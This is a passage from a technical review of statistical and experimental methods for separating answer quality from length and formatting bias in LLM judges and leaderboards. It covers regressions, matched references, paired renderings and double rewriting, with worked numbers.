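where λ is the strength of the penalty on quality and 1/τ² the strength of the penalty on bias.

If half of 30 answers are long and half are short, and the long ones average 1 point higher in apparent quality, then N·Cov(φ, x) and N·Var(x) are both 7.5. With the penalties that the researchers used, λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the estimated bias is 7.5 / 7.6 = 0.99, so the correction treats almost the whole gap as bias. With the same verdicts but 1/τ² = 10, the estimate is 7.5 / 17.5 = 0.43, and more than half of the gap counts as quality. The weaker penalty gives the higher estimate because one large bias coefficient then incurs a much smaller penalty than spreading the gap over 30 separate qualities.

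This procedure, like the local regression of Huang and colleagues, is valid only if quality and length are unrelated among the answers. Choosing the penalty by its fit to the data (empirical Bayes) still requires this assumption, because each penalty gives a different split that fits the verdicts equally well.

Some statisticians openly adopt the assumption as a definition. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) defines an item's intrinsic score as the part of its strength that its measured features can't explain, so intrinsic scores and features are uncorrelated by construction. A score defined this way is a good measure of strength not explained by length, but that is a poor definition of quality.

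### Why leaderboards can estimate a coefficient

Arena and AlpacaEval estimate a strength for each model, not a quality for each answer. A model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next, and that variation is enough to identify a length coefficient. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes static covariates, which have the same value in every comparison involving an item, from dynamic ones, which change between comparisons. A static covariate can be absorbed into the items' strengths, as length was in the proof above.

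A cycle of results shows why model strengths can't absorb the effect of a dynamic covariate. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Strengths alone can't produce this, since A would have to be stronger than B, B than C, and C than A. Suppose also that, in each match-up, the model that wins more often writes answers one unit longer. If c is the length coefficient, adding up the log-odds around the cycle cancels the strengths and leaves 3c, so c must be 0.41. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, the three length differences would add up to zero and c would cancel too. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) uses such cycles to establish when a coefficient is identified. The general condition, given in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, is that no combination of the model columns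 and the other covariates in the regression reproduces the length column exactly.

Two models are enough to estimate a length coefficient if the difference in length between their answers varies across prompts. If A wins 69% of the prompts on which its answer is one unit longer than B's and 50% of those on which it is one unit shorter, the log-odds are 0.8 and 0. The length coefficient is therefore 0.4, and A's predicted win rate at equal length is 60%. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes the same kind of regression in Arena-Hard-v2, another automatic benchmark. That regression fits a strength for each model together with a relative-length term.

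But the regression can identify the coefficient without identifying the bias. A judge who is indifferent to length would give the same 69% and 50% if A's answers, relative to B's, were better on the prompts where they were longer. If the judge's bias is c per unit of extra length, and relative quality rises by k per unit, the regression estimates c + k. The evaluator has moved the trade-off from the differences between answers to the differences between prompts, where it is harder to notice because the software now returns a precise estimate without a prior.

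The sign of k depends on the task. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers to reasoning problems tended to be longer than right ones for nearly every model tested. The pattern held well below the maximum length, so truncation can't fully explain it. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found the same pattern in all four combinations of model and dataset it examined. Part of the pattern may come from the difficulty of the questions, and comparing two models on the same question removes some of that effect. If some of the pattern remains, with c = 0.2 and k = −0.5 for example, the regression gives −0.3, and an analyst would conclude that the judge is biased against long answers when it actually favors them.

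In tasks where a grader checks answers against a list of required points, k is more likely to be positive. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instructed two models to give concise, default or detailed answers to clinical questions. The median answer from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900, and both models' scores rose with length. Because the experiment changed the instruction, it rules out the explanation that some questions call for longer answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model that tries to be thorough also includes more content, and the researchers say their slope combines the two effects. They also applied the slope, estimated from two models, to all ten models on their benchmark. For these reasons, they present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis, a check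 on how much the results depend on an assumption.

### Where the correction helped and where it hurt

To test how a correction affects accuracy, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers of known quality to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Five answers in each set were entirely true. About half of the answers, chosen independently of quality, also had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after every statement. A judge compared every pair in both orders. The researchers then measured top-k recall, the share of the five best answers that appeared in the resulting top five, which would be 0.17 by guessing.

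| Judge | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheap judges. It made no difference to the seven that already ranked the answers perfectly, and it slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which mildly preferred shorter answers. The fifteenth judge, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, was too weak to rank the answers with or without the correction.

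The gains are large, but only those for Llama and Qwen, which had ten answer sets each, are statistically significant. The other three judges had three to five sets each, too few for any result to reach significance on the test used. The strongest judges showed no gain because they already had perfect scores. This task was easy for them, but they may still be biased on harder ones. The full statistical model was also no more accurate than a much simpler method, which removes the part of each answer's score that is predicted by its length. Both averaged 0.85 across the five cheap judges.

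The experiment also satisfies the prior's assumption, because the researchers added the empty clauses without regard to quality. Results on existing datasets were mixed.

LLMBar contains answer pairs with human labels, and in its adversarial subsets the worse answer looks better on the surface. In the Neighbor subset, people preferred the longer answer in only 13% of pairs, while the judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred it in 40%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86 on Neighbor and from 0.63 to 0.80 on Manual, another adversarial subset. On the Natural subset, where the judge and people chose the longer answer about equally often, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93.

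Xu and colleagues point out that they fitted this correction to human labels, so it had information that the unsupervised version lacks. The Neighbor result also calls for caution because, if people preferred the longer answer in 13% of pairs, a rule that always picked the shorter one would agree with them about 87% of the time without using a judge. The gain confirms that the judge's preference for longer answers was a mistake on these pairs, but it is weak evidence that the corrected judge could recognize good answers elsewhere.

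The correction lowered recall on two other datasets. SummEval contains machine-written summaries of news articles with human quality scores, and the longer summaries tend to score higher. Correcting for length reduced top-k recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, it reduced recall of the top two from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which favors detailed answers. The correction may have removed either real quality or a preference that the judge and GPT-4 share.

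In simulations, the benefit of correcting for length shrinks steadily as the correlation between quality and length rises, and eventually the correction does harm. This happened at a correlation of 0.22 when the judge's bias was weak and 0.60 when it was strong, because a strong bias does more damage if left uncorrected. The threshold also changed with the number of answers, so an evaluator can't use any single correlation as a cutoff. In a separate simulation with an unbiased judge, estimating a bias that wasn't there reduced recall from 0.86 to 0.79, so correcting as a precaution can make results worse.

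### Checking the correction against trusted labels

Since the right decision depends on a correlation that the verdicts don't reveal, Xu and colleagues propose a direct test, which they call a trusted-anchor gate. It works as follows:

1. Choose a sample of answer pairs and obtain trusted verdicts on them, either from people or from a much stronger judge. These are the anchors.
2. Rank the answers from the cheap judge's verdicts twice, with and without the correction.
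3. Count how many anchors each ranking agrees with.
4. Use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

The evaluator repeats this for each combination of judge, feature and type of task, because a correction that helps GPT-4o mini on factual questions may hurt it on summaries.

The researchers tested the procedure on 60 sets of answers from five judges, resampling the anchors 100 times for each set. The table gives the results for different numbers of anchors. Where the correction helped, recall was 0.61 without it and 0.85 when it was always on.

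| Anchors | Correction used where it would help | Resulting recall | Correction used where it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.67 | 2 of 6,000 decisions |
| 10 | 34% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 60 | 51% | 0.74 | 0 |

The test is much better at preventing harm than at producing gains. With 40 anchors, it missed two-fifths of the opportunities to help and achieved a little over 60% of the possible gain. The zeros in the last column come from only 60 independent sets, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6% of sets.

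Forty anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 cost of the cheap judge's verdicts for one set. If the evaluator reuses the decision for 100 similar sets, the total falls to $0.0154 per set, compared with $0.28 for a frontier judge that needs no correction. Reuse is safe only while the relationship between length and quality stays about the same, so a new kind of task needs new anchors. Anchors labeled by humans would cost far more.

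An evaluator can apply the same idea to a leaderboard, but will usually need more labels. Only the anchors on which the two rankings predict different winners help to choose between them. Suppose the evaluator collects 200 trusted verdicts, and the adjusted and unadjusted rankings disagree on 40 of them. If the adjusted ranking is right on 25 of those and the unadjusted one on 15, the adjusted ranking has done better, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally good. Rankings tend to differ only in the order of close competitors, so it makes sense to collect most of the labels on pairs of models that the adjustment would swap.

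The labels also have to match the target. For the warranted preference, which gives credit for content but not for length itself, the labels should come from people with the time and knowledge to check each answer's content. Quick votes from ordinary users would test whether the adjustment moves the ranking closer to their overall preference, including any taste for length.

### Putting human scores into the regression

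Trusted labels can help identify a bias coefficient as well as approve or reject a correction. If people score every answer, the analyst can replace the unknown quality θ_i with the measured score. The coefficient is then identified because changes in θ_i can no longer offset changes in it.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used this approach to study self-preference, the tendency of a language-model judge to favor its own answers. A judge that gives itself high marks may be biased, or it may simply write better answers. The researchers collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three trained raters score each one on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and had the nine models score them too. Leaving out the constants for each judge and each quality, their regression is

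judge's score = β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (answer from a sibling model) + error

The coefficient γ is how much higher a judge scores its own answer than an equally good answer by an unrelated model. It was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B. The effects were small, but comparable to the difference in average score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which was only about 0.02.

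As a check, the researchers added answer length to the regression, transformed with tanh as in AlpacaEval. When the regression left out the human scores, longer answers were associated with higher marks from the judges. With the human scores included, that association essentially disappeared, and the estimates of self-preference barely changed. An evaluator with only the judges' scores would have found a length effect and might have removed it, even though the human raters also gave those longer answers higher marks.

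This doesn't prove that the longer answers were better, because the raters may have liked length for its own sake. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats human ratings as unbiased and assumes that people and judges share any other biases. A regression with human scores as the reference measures only how much more a judge favors length than people do.

### How judges' weights on style differ from people's

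Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate that excess directly for many features of style at once. They assume that

judge's score = β × human score + γ × (features of the answers)

The judge's score is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each possible verdict. A regression is then fitted to predict the human verdicts from that score and the features. A positive γ means that the judge gives a feature more weight than people do, and a negative γ means that it gives the feature less.

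The coefficient on length was negative for all six judges tested, meaning that they favored short answers more than people did. It ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1 nano on a sample of up to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench, which scores answers against detailed criteria. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, showed the same pattern. The coefficients on bold text were positive on the Arena data, from 0.25 to 0.77, so the judges favored it more than people did.

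A judge can reward length, but less than people do. Suppose that one unit of extra length adds 1.0 to the score people give an answer and 0.4 to the score the judge gives it, a gap of 0.6. Removing the judge's preference for length widens the gap to 1.0. This is why Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a correction can move a judge further from people when both value the feature.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Dubois and colleagues that length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to the level of analysis. They compare individual verdicts, which they consider more direct evidence, while AlpacaEval's correlation is calculated across whole models. The coefficients may also be negative because the judge recognizes good content only imperfectly and longer answers tend to contain more of it. Length would then help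 to predict the human verdict even if the judge and people had the same preference for length. Maia Polo and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally, and they describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

The direction of the difference also depends on the subject. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that Reddit users preferred concise, informal replies to questions about academic life, while GPT-5.1 favored longer and more formal ones. The judge and the users agreed only about 30% of the time on that data and a similar set of legal questions, which is below chance, compared with about 70% on three general collections of human preferences. The researchers estimated the differences on the general collections with length held constant, and some concerned matters that no style adjustment would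 affect. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were less favorable than people to answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, suggest that such disagreements arise largely because judges give different weights to features they assess similarly. They asked 21 judges which of two answers was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. One can therefore keep a judge's attribute verdicts and fit new weights to trusted labels. Doing so raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a test on three datasets, most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

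With that many labels, fitting the weights has a clear advantage over setting the weight on length to zero, because the labels determine whether length should count for or against an answer. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose answer tended to be preferred in Nectar and rejected in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K. Fitting helps less when judges fail to detect the relevant difference, because new weights can't correct a wrong assessment. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

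### Removing length bias without improving accuracy

A correction can also remove the bias without making the judge more accurate. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) located a direction that tracked answer length in the internal activations of each of 41 open judges, and removed it while the judge was running. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with human labels didn't change.

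The most likely explanation is that a judge that stops rewarding length still needs another way to recognize the better answer. In the Moon experiment, the cheap judges could tell true statements from false ones reasonably well, so removing the effect of elaboration uncovered a good ranking. But on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, so there was much less of a good ranking to uncover. The judges' activations did contain some of the missing information. A small classifier that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on those activations, using human labels, reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features.

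A fall in the correlation between length and verdict is poor evidence that an adjustment worked, because any sufficiently strong correction will cause it, even one that removes quality. The relevant evidence is how agreement with trusted labels changes after the adjustment.

The same labels can show in advance how much adjusting for length could matter. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well a classifier that knows only the lengths of the two answers can predict the human verdict on pairs it wasn't trained on. It was right 96% of the time on RewardBench 2, 80% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, 59% on Arena votes and 52% on JudgeBench. On a benchmark like JudgeBench, length is almost useless for predicting which answer people consider better, so a judge that strongly favors longer answers is probably making mistakes that an adjustment could reduce. On one like RewardBench 2, adjusting for length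 can help or harm a great deal, depending on whether people prefer the longer or the shorter answers, so an evaluator should check the labels before deciding whether to adjust.

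## Holding content or length fixed by matching and rewriting

A length regression predicts how a judge would treat answers that don't exist, such as a shorter version of a long answer. An evaluator who controls what the judge sees can often obtain such answers and collect verdicts on them directly. The simplest alternatives to regression only regroup existing verdicts, and they share some of its problems. Showing the judge the same content at two lengths takes more work, but it can measure the judge's length preference separately from the quality of the answers.

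### Averaging over longer and shorter answers

The length-balanced win rate is a form of stratification. The evaluator splits the prompts by whether the model's answer is longer or shorter than its opponent's, calculates a win rate for each group, and averages the two with equal weight.

Suppose model A writes the longer answer on 180 of 200 prompts and wins 117 of those (65%). On the other 20 it writes the shorter answer and wins 9 (45%). Its raw win rate is 126 / 200 = 63%, and its length-balanced win rate is (65% + 45%) / 2 = 55%. The standard error rises from 3.4 points to 5.8 because 20 verdicts carry half the weight. Changing one loss to a win moves the balanced rate by 2.5 points in the small group, compared with 0.3 points in the large group. If A had written the shorter answer on only four prompts, changing one of those verdicts would move the rate by 12.5 points.

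Equal weights can also remove a real difference in quality. Suppose that on every prompt exactly one of models G and H includes a useful extra point, and the answer with that point is longer and wins 80% of the time. If G has the extra point on 140 of 200 prompts, its raw win rate is (112 + 12) / 200 = 62%. Its length-balanced win rate is (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50%, because equal weights cancel the advantage G gained by including a useful point more often.

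Another simple correction is the length-normalized win rate, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues found that a logistic curve worked best among the functions they tried. The result no longer behaves like a win rate, because the rates for the two models need not add up to 100%. For example, suppose a wordy model has a raw win rate of 66% and its opponent has 34%. If the divisors are 1.2 and 0.8, the normalized rates are 55% and 42.5%, which add up to 97.5%.

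Dubois and colleagues compared both methods with the raw win rate and their own regression. Gameability is again how much a model's score changes when it is asked for concise or detailed answers. The last column shows how many points GPT-4 gained over its raw win rate in the earlier test where they cut its answers short.

| Win rate | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from cutting answers |
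|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled (regression) | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |

The correlations are too close together to settle much, but the last column is strong evidence against the length-balanced rate. Cutting the answers raised it from 3.7% to about 44.5%. Nearly all the altered answers were shorter than the baseline's and lost. The few intact answers that were longer had been chosen because they were much better than the baseline's, and they counted for half the score. An evaluator could prevent this by refusing to report a balanced rate when either group has fewer than, say, 50 prompts. Normalization is least affected by the attack because it only rescales the raw rate, so a very low rate stays low.

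### Reference answers of matched length

AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, changes the opponent's answers so that both answers are of similar length, instead of reweighting the verdicts. Hu and colleagues, who designed it, assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and its information mass, which grows with length. Matching lengths should roughly equalize information mass, so that the verdict depends on desirability.

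The benchmark contains five sets of GPT-4 answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, each set written within a different word range. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same range. The table shows how the five sets did against GPT-4's usual answers, which average 364 words.

| Word range | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
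| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate falls in the last row, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower desirability of very long answers. The length-controlled rate falls much further, by 18 points. That may be an artifact, since few of the answers, at around 900 words, can have been as short as the baseline's, so the regression would have had to extrapolate.

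Twenty-five people who worked with language models judged the same pairs as GPT-4. GPT-4's win rates differed from theirs by 2 to 5 points on AlpacaEval's ordinary pairs, across nine combinations of model and instruction, but by at most 1.2 points on matched pairs. Matching therefore seems to remove most of the disagreement between GPT-4 and people, at least in average win rate.

Hu and colleagues also argue that length-controlled win rates are unreliable because they differ from human win rates on ordinary pairs by up to 24 points. This is not a fair test, because the regression estimates the preference at equal length, whereas people judging ordinary pairs give their overall preference. The human verdicts on matched pairs are a better standard.

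| Answers tested | People, matched pairs | Judge, matched pairs | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 29.6% | 28.4% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 56.0% | 55.4% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 7.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 42.0% | 43.0% | 50.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 8.6% | 7.4% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 40.0% | 38.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

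By this standard, length control is closer than the raw rate on detailed answers for all three models. On concise answers from Llama and Qwen, it is too high by 18 and 22 points respectively. The regression may raise the rate too much for short answers, but the matching may also be too loose. A 40-word answer counts as matched with a reference from the 0–200 word range, where references average 146 words.

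AdapAlpaca can also measure how much of an apparent improvement depends on length. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to make answers longer. In three sizes of the open model Tülu 2, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. With length-matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% of the original gains.

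Two answers matched at 500 words can still differ in formatting, tone, and how many of the words add anything, so a judge that rewards the appearance of substance can prefer the more elaborate one. By Hu and colleagues' measure, average information mass rises by only 26% between the shortest and the longest references, while length rises more than sixfold. Much of the extra length is presumably elaboration, so matching will often pair a padded answer with a padded reference, and the answer will lose little for its padding.

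The strength of the reference answer also depends on the length of the tested model's answer. A 199-word answer is compared with a reference from a set that won 20.7% of its contests with GPT-4's usual answers, while a 201-word answer is compared with one from a set that won 47.3%. Two models with the same AdapAlpaca score may therefore have been compared with references of very different strength. But AdapAlpaca keeps every prompt in the comparison, which avoids the selection problem that arises when an evaluator keeps only pairs that happen to be equally long.

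An evaluator can match on quality instead of length and see whether length still affects the judge's choice. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for models that judge recorded speech, using pairs from a spoken version of Chatbot Arena that people had rated as ties. Every judge significantly preferred the longer recording. The effect on the ranking of systems was small, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favor particular systems. This method measures how much more a judge favors length than people do, so it can't detect a preference for length that judges and people share.

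### The same content at two lengths

Xu and colleagues, who proved that verdicts on a fixed set of answers can't separate quality from length bias, also propose a way round the problem. In their paired rendering design, the judge sees each piece of content in a terse and a verbose version. The verbose version adds the same kind of empty clauses as in their experiment with answers about the Moon. Both versions have the same quality, θ, so it cancels when the judge compares them. If c is the judge's bias toward the verbose version and κ its preference for the first position, then

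log-odds that the verbose version wins when shown first = c + κ

log-odds that the verbose version wins when shown second = c − κ

If the verbose version wins 80% of the time when shown first and 65% when shown second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.62. Their average is c, 1.00, and half their difference is κ, 0.38. The evaluator can calculate both without knowing how good any of the answers are.

In the main experiment, each set had 15 contents in two versions, making 30 answers. Four open judges each compared every pair of answers in both orders for six sets, which gave 24 sets and 20,880 verdicts in total. As the earlier proof predicts, the verdicts could not determine c when every version could have its own quality, but they could when the two versions of each content had to share one quality.

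They also varied the size of the sets and measured how sharply the verdicts distinguished between values of c. The measure is the difference in log-likelihood, in nats, between the best and worst values of c within 1 of the estimate.

| Contents per set | Verdicts per set | Separate qualities | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0 nats | 75.3 nats |
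| 40 | 6,320 | 0 nats | 172.7 nats |

A difference of 10.8 nats means the recorded verdicts are about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of c as under the worst, so even eight contents are informative.

Penalizing large differences in quality too heavily can still distort the estimate. With 40 contents per set, a weak penalty moved c by an average of 0.09 from its best-fitting value without a penalty, and a strong one moved it by 0.66, toward zero. A weak penalty or none is sensible here.

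An evaluator could use such an estimate to improve a leaderboard regression. The length coefficient in an ordinary regression combines the judge's bias, c, with k, the amount by which quality rises with length. A paired design estimates c alone, so the evaluator can subtract only that part. In the earlier AlpacaEval example, a length coefficient of 0.8 and a transformed length difference of 0.4 reduced a raw win rate of 60.3% to 52.5%. If a paired experiment on the same length scale gave c = 0.2, the correction would be 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the win rate would be

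logistic(0.42 − 0.08) = 58.4%

This estimates the warranted preference, which ordinary length control doesn't do. It works even when two models never write equally long answers, because the judge's bias is measured in a separate experiment. But it assumes that padding in real answers affects the judge much as the clauses in the experiment do.

### Rewriting twice

Evaluators can also rewrite real answers instead of constructing them from a list of statements. A language model can lengthen an answer on request, but it usually changes other things too, such as spelling and layout. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. To measure how length affects a reward model's scores, they have GPT-4o lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original. Any unintended changes affect both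 rewrites, so their effects should cancel.

One example is a forum answer about video game controls, written without capital letters. A reward model gave it 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and after GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, it scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length added 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007. Most of the apparent benefit of length probably came from cleaner prose.

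Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer, since the first letter of a film review should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos without being instructed to, so comparing originals with single rewrites made an initial vowel appear to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew as the researchers added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. It also stayed near zero in a test of whether length affects a sentiment classifier's output, even when the researchers selected reviews so that the longer ones were mostly positive.

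On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short answers. One of those models was trained to correct several biases in another, including length bias. Reber and colleagues found that it had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalize complexity.

The proof that the method works assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions. That is plausible for typos but doubtful for length. Shortening an answer may delete a fact that lengthening it again can't restore, and lengthening may add a new one. In one example, GPT-4o lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives by explaining each item, which some readers would find useful. The estimated effect of length then includes the value of the explanations. Lengthening short answers and shortening long ones can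 also have different effects, so an evaluator should choose the direction that matches the question.

### Experiments with formatting and wording

Formatting is easier to manipulate than length because software can remove headings and bold text without changing a word. Soumik found that five judges mostly preferred markdown to prose with the same content, but their preferences varied by topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference, and GPT-4o favored prose by 45 percentage points. Each of these figures comes from only 20 comparisons, but the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on using a single formatting coefficient for all prompts.

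Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before a judge compares models. This measures the preference at equal formatting directly, without estimating a coefficient. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict was less effective, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward markdown only from 0.76 to 0.60. Tables and code blocks help people read technical answers, so an evaluator might keep those and remove only bold text and decorative headings.

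A regression on existing votes gives a much less stable estimate because the result depends on which covariates are included. In the Compar:IA data, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11.0% when they adjusted for the models, other formatting, length and other features of the text. The estimate rose to 19.0% when they left out length and the other text features. An arena could avoid this dependence by removing bold formatting from a random half of its answers before visitors see them. Apart from chance, any difference in win rate between the two halves would then be due to the bold formatting.

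Rewrites that change wording need more checking. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had language models review 126 papers in versions that read as if a native or a non-native speaker of English had written them. Under the default prompt, the reviewer favored the native version of 17% of papers and the non-native version of 21%, and showed no preference on the rest. Under a prompt labeled "Biased", the figures were 44% and 10%. Including such a prompt is good practice because it shows that the rewrites differed enough for a bias to appear, which makes the null result under the default prompt more informative.

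### When a rewrite changes more than intended

Models asked to rewrite an answer sometimes don't make the requested change. Soumik asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50 expanded answers, and 16 came out shorter than the originals. When Soumik scored the answers by actual length, three of the five judges preferred the longer one. One passage of the paper still reports that all the judges preferred concise answers, apparently because it was written before this correction. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. When they asked it to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

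An evaluator should therefore measure the length of every rewrite and have people compare a sample with the originals for lost or added content. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check two of their seven manipulations, added length and changed tone, and report that these rewrites kept the rated quality of the originals. Four of the other manipulations avoid the problem because they leave the answer unchanged and only attach a note, such as a claim that 92% of reviewers found it helpful.

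The effect of length also depends on what the extra words are. GPT-4o mini penalizes obvious filler but rewards elaboration, so two rewriting experiments on the same judge could give coefficients with opposite signs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times the length, with more explanation and the same final answer. It then measured how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one.

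| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Four of the five did worse with the verbose solutions, which is the opposite of the usual length bias. An adjustment that assumed they favored length would have made their verdicts less accurate. An experiment has to add the kind of words that the models on a leaderboard add if it is to be useful for that leaderboard. The evaluator can read a sample of long answers, see whether the extra length is mostly restatement, caveats or worked steps, and write the rewriting instruction to match.

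Rewriting answers and judging them costs little when the judge is a language model. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, rewriting a model's 805 AlpacaEval answers twice would cost about $2, or somewhat more if the answers are longer than the reviews. At the July 2026 prices that Xu and colleagues list for GPT-4o mini, the 870 verdicts on a set of 15 paired contents would cost roughly five cents. Human verdicts and human checks of the rewrites are far more expensive.

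### Choosing between a design and a regression

Controlling a feature by design is better than adjusting for it by regression when the evaluator can rerun the judge and can easily change the feature without changing the content. Formatting is the clearest case, because an automatic benchmark can exclude it by showing the judge plain text. Design is also better when two models' answer lengths barely overlap, because a regression would then depend mostly on its assumed formula. The same is true when a small difference will decide which of two models a company buys.

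The best way to handle length depends on the target. If the product has a word limit, the evaluator should include that limit in both models' prompts and judge what they write, which measures the equal-length preference without rewriting. If the target is the warranted preference, a paired experiment on the judge is more useful than matching because it estimates the judge's length bias, which the evaluator can subtract while keeping the credit responses earn for content. The evaluator can reuse that estimate for every model on the benchmark, but should repeat the experiment when the judge, its prompt or the type of task changes.

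Regression is still necessary for votes already cast, because nobody can show those voters a different version of the answer. It is also more practical when there are many features to adjust for, since running a separate experiment on each is laborious. An arena that relies on regression can test its coefficients by showing rewritten answers in a small random share of new contests. If removing bold text changes the win rate by much less than the coefficient predicts, the regression is probably also adjusting away the effect of something else that tends to accompany bold text.

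## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Anyone who adjusts existing votes by regression has to decide how to measure length, which other features to include and how to handle ties. Published leaderboards differ on these choices, and some of the choices can move a win rate by several points. If evaluators choose after seeing which model each option favors, the ranking may reflect their expectations as much as the votes. Clinical trialists have the same problem, and they guard against it mainly by writing down the analysis before they see the results.

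### Forking paths

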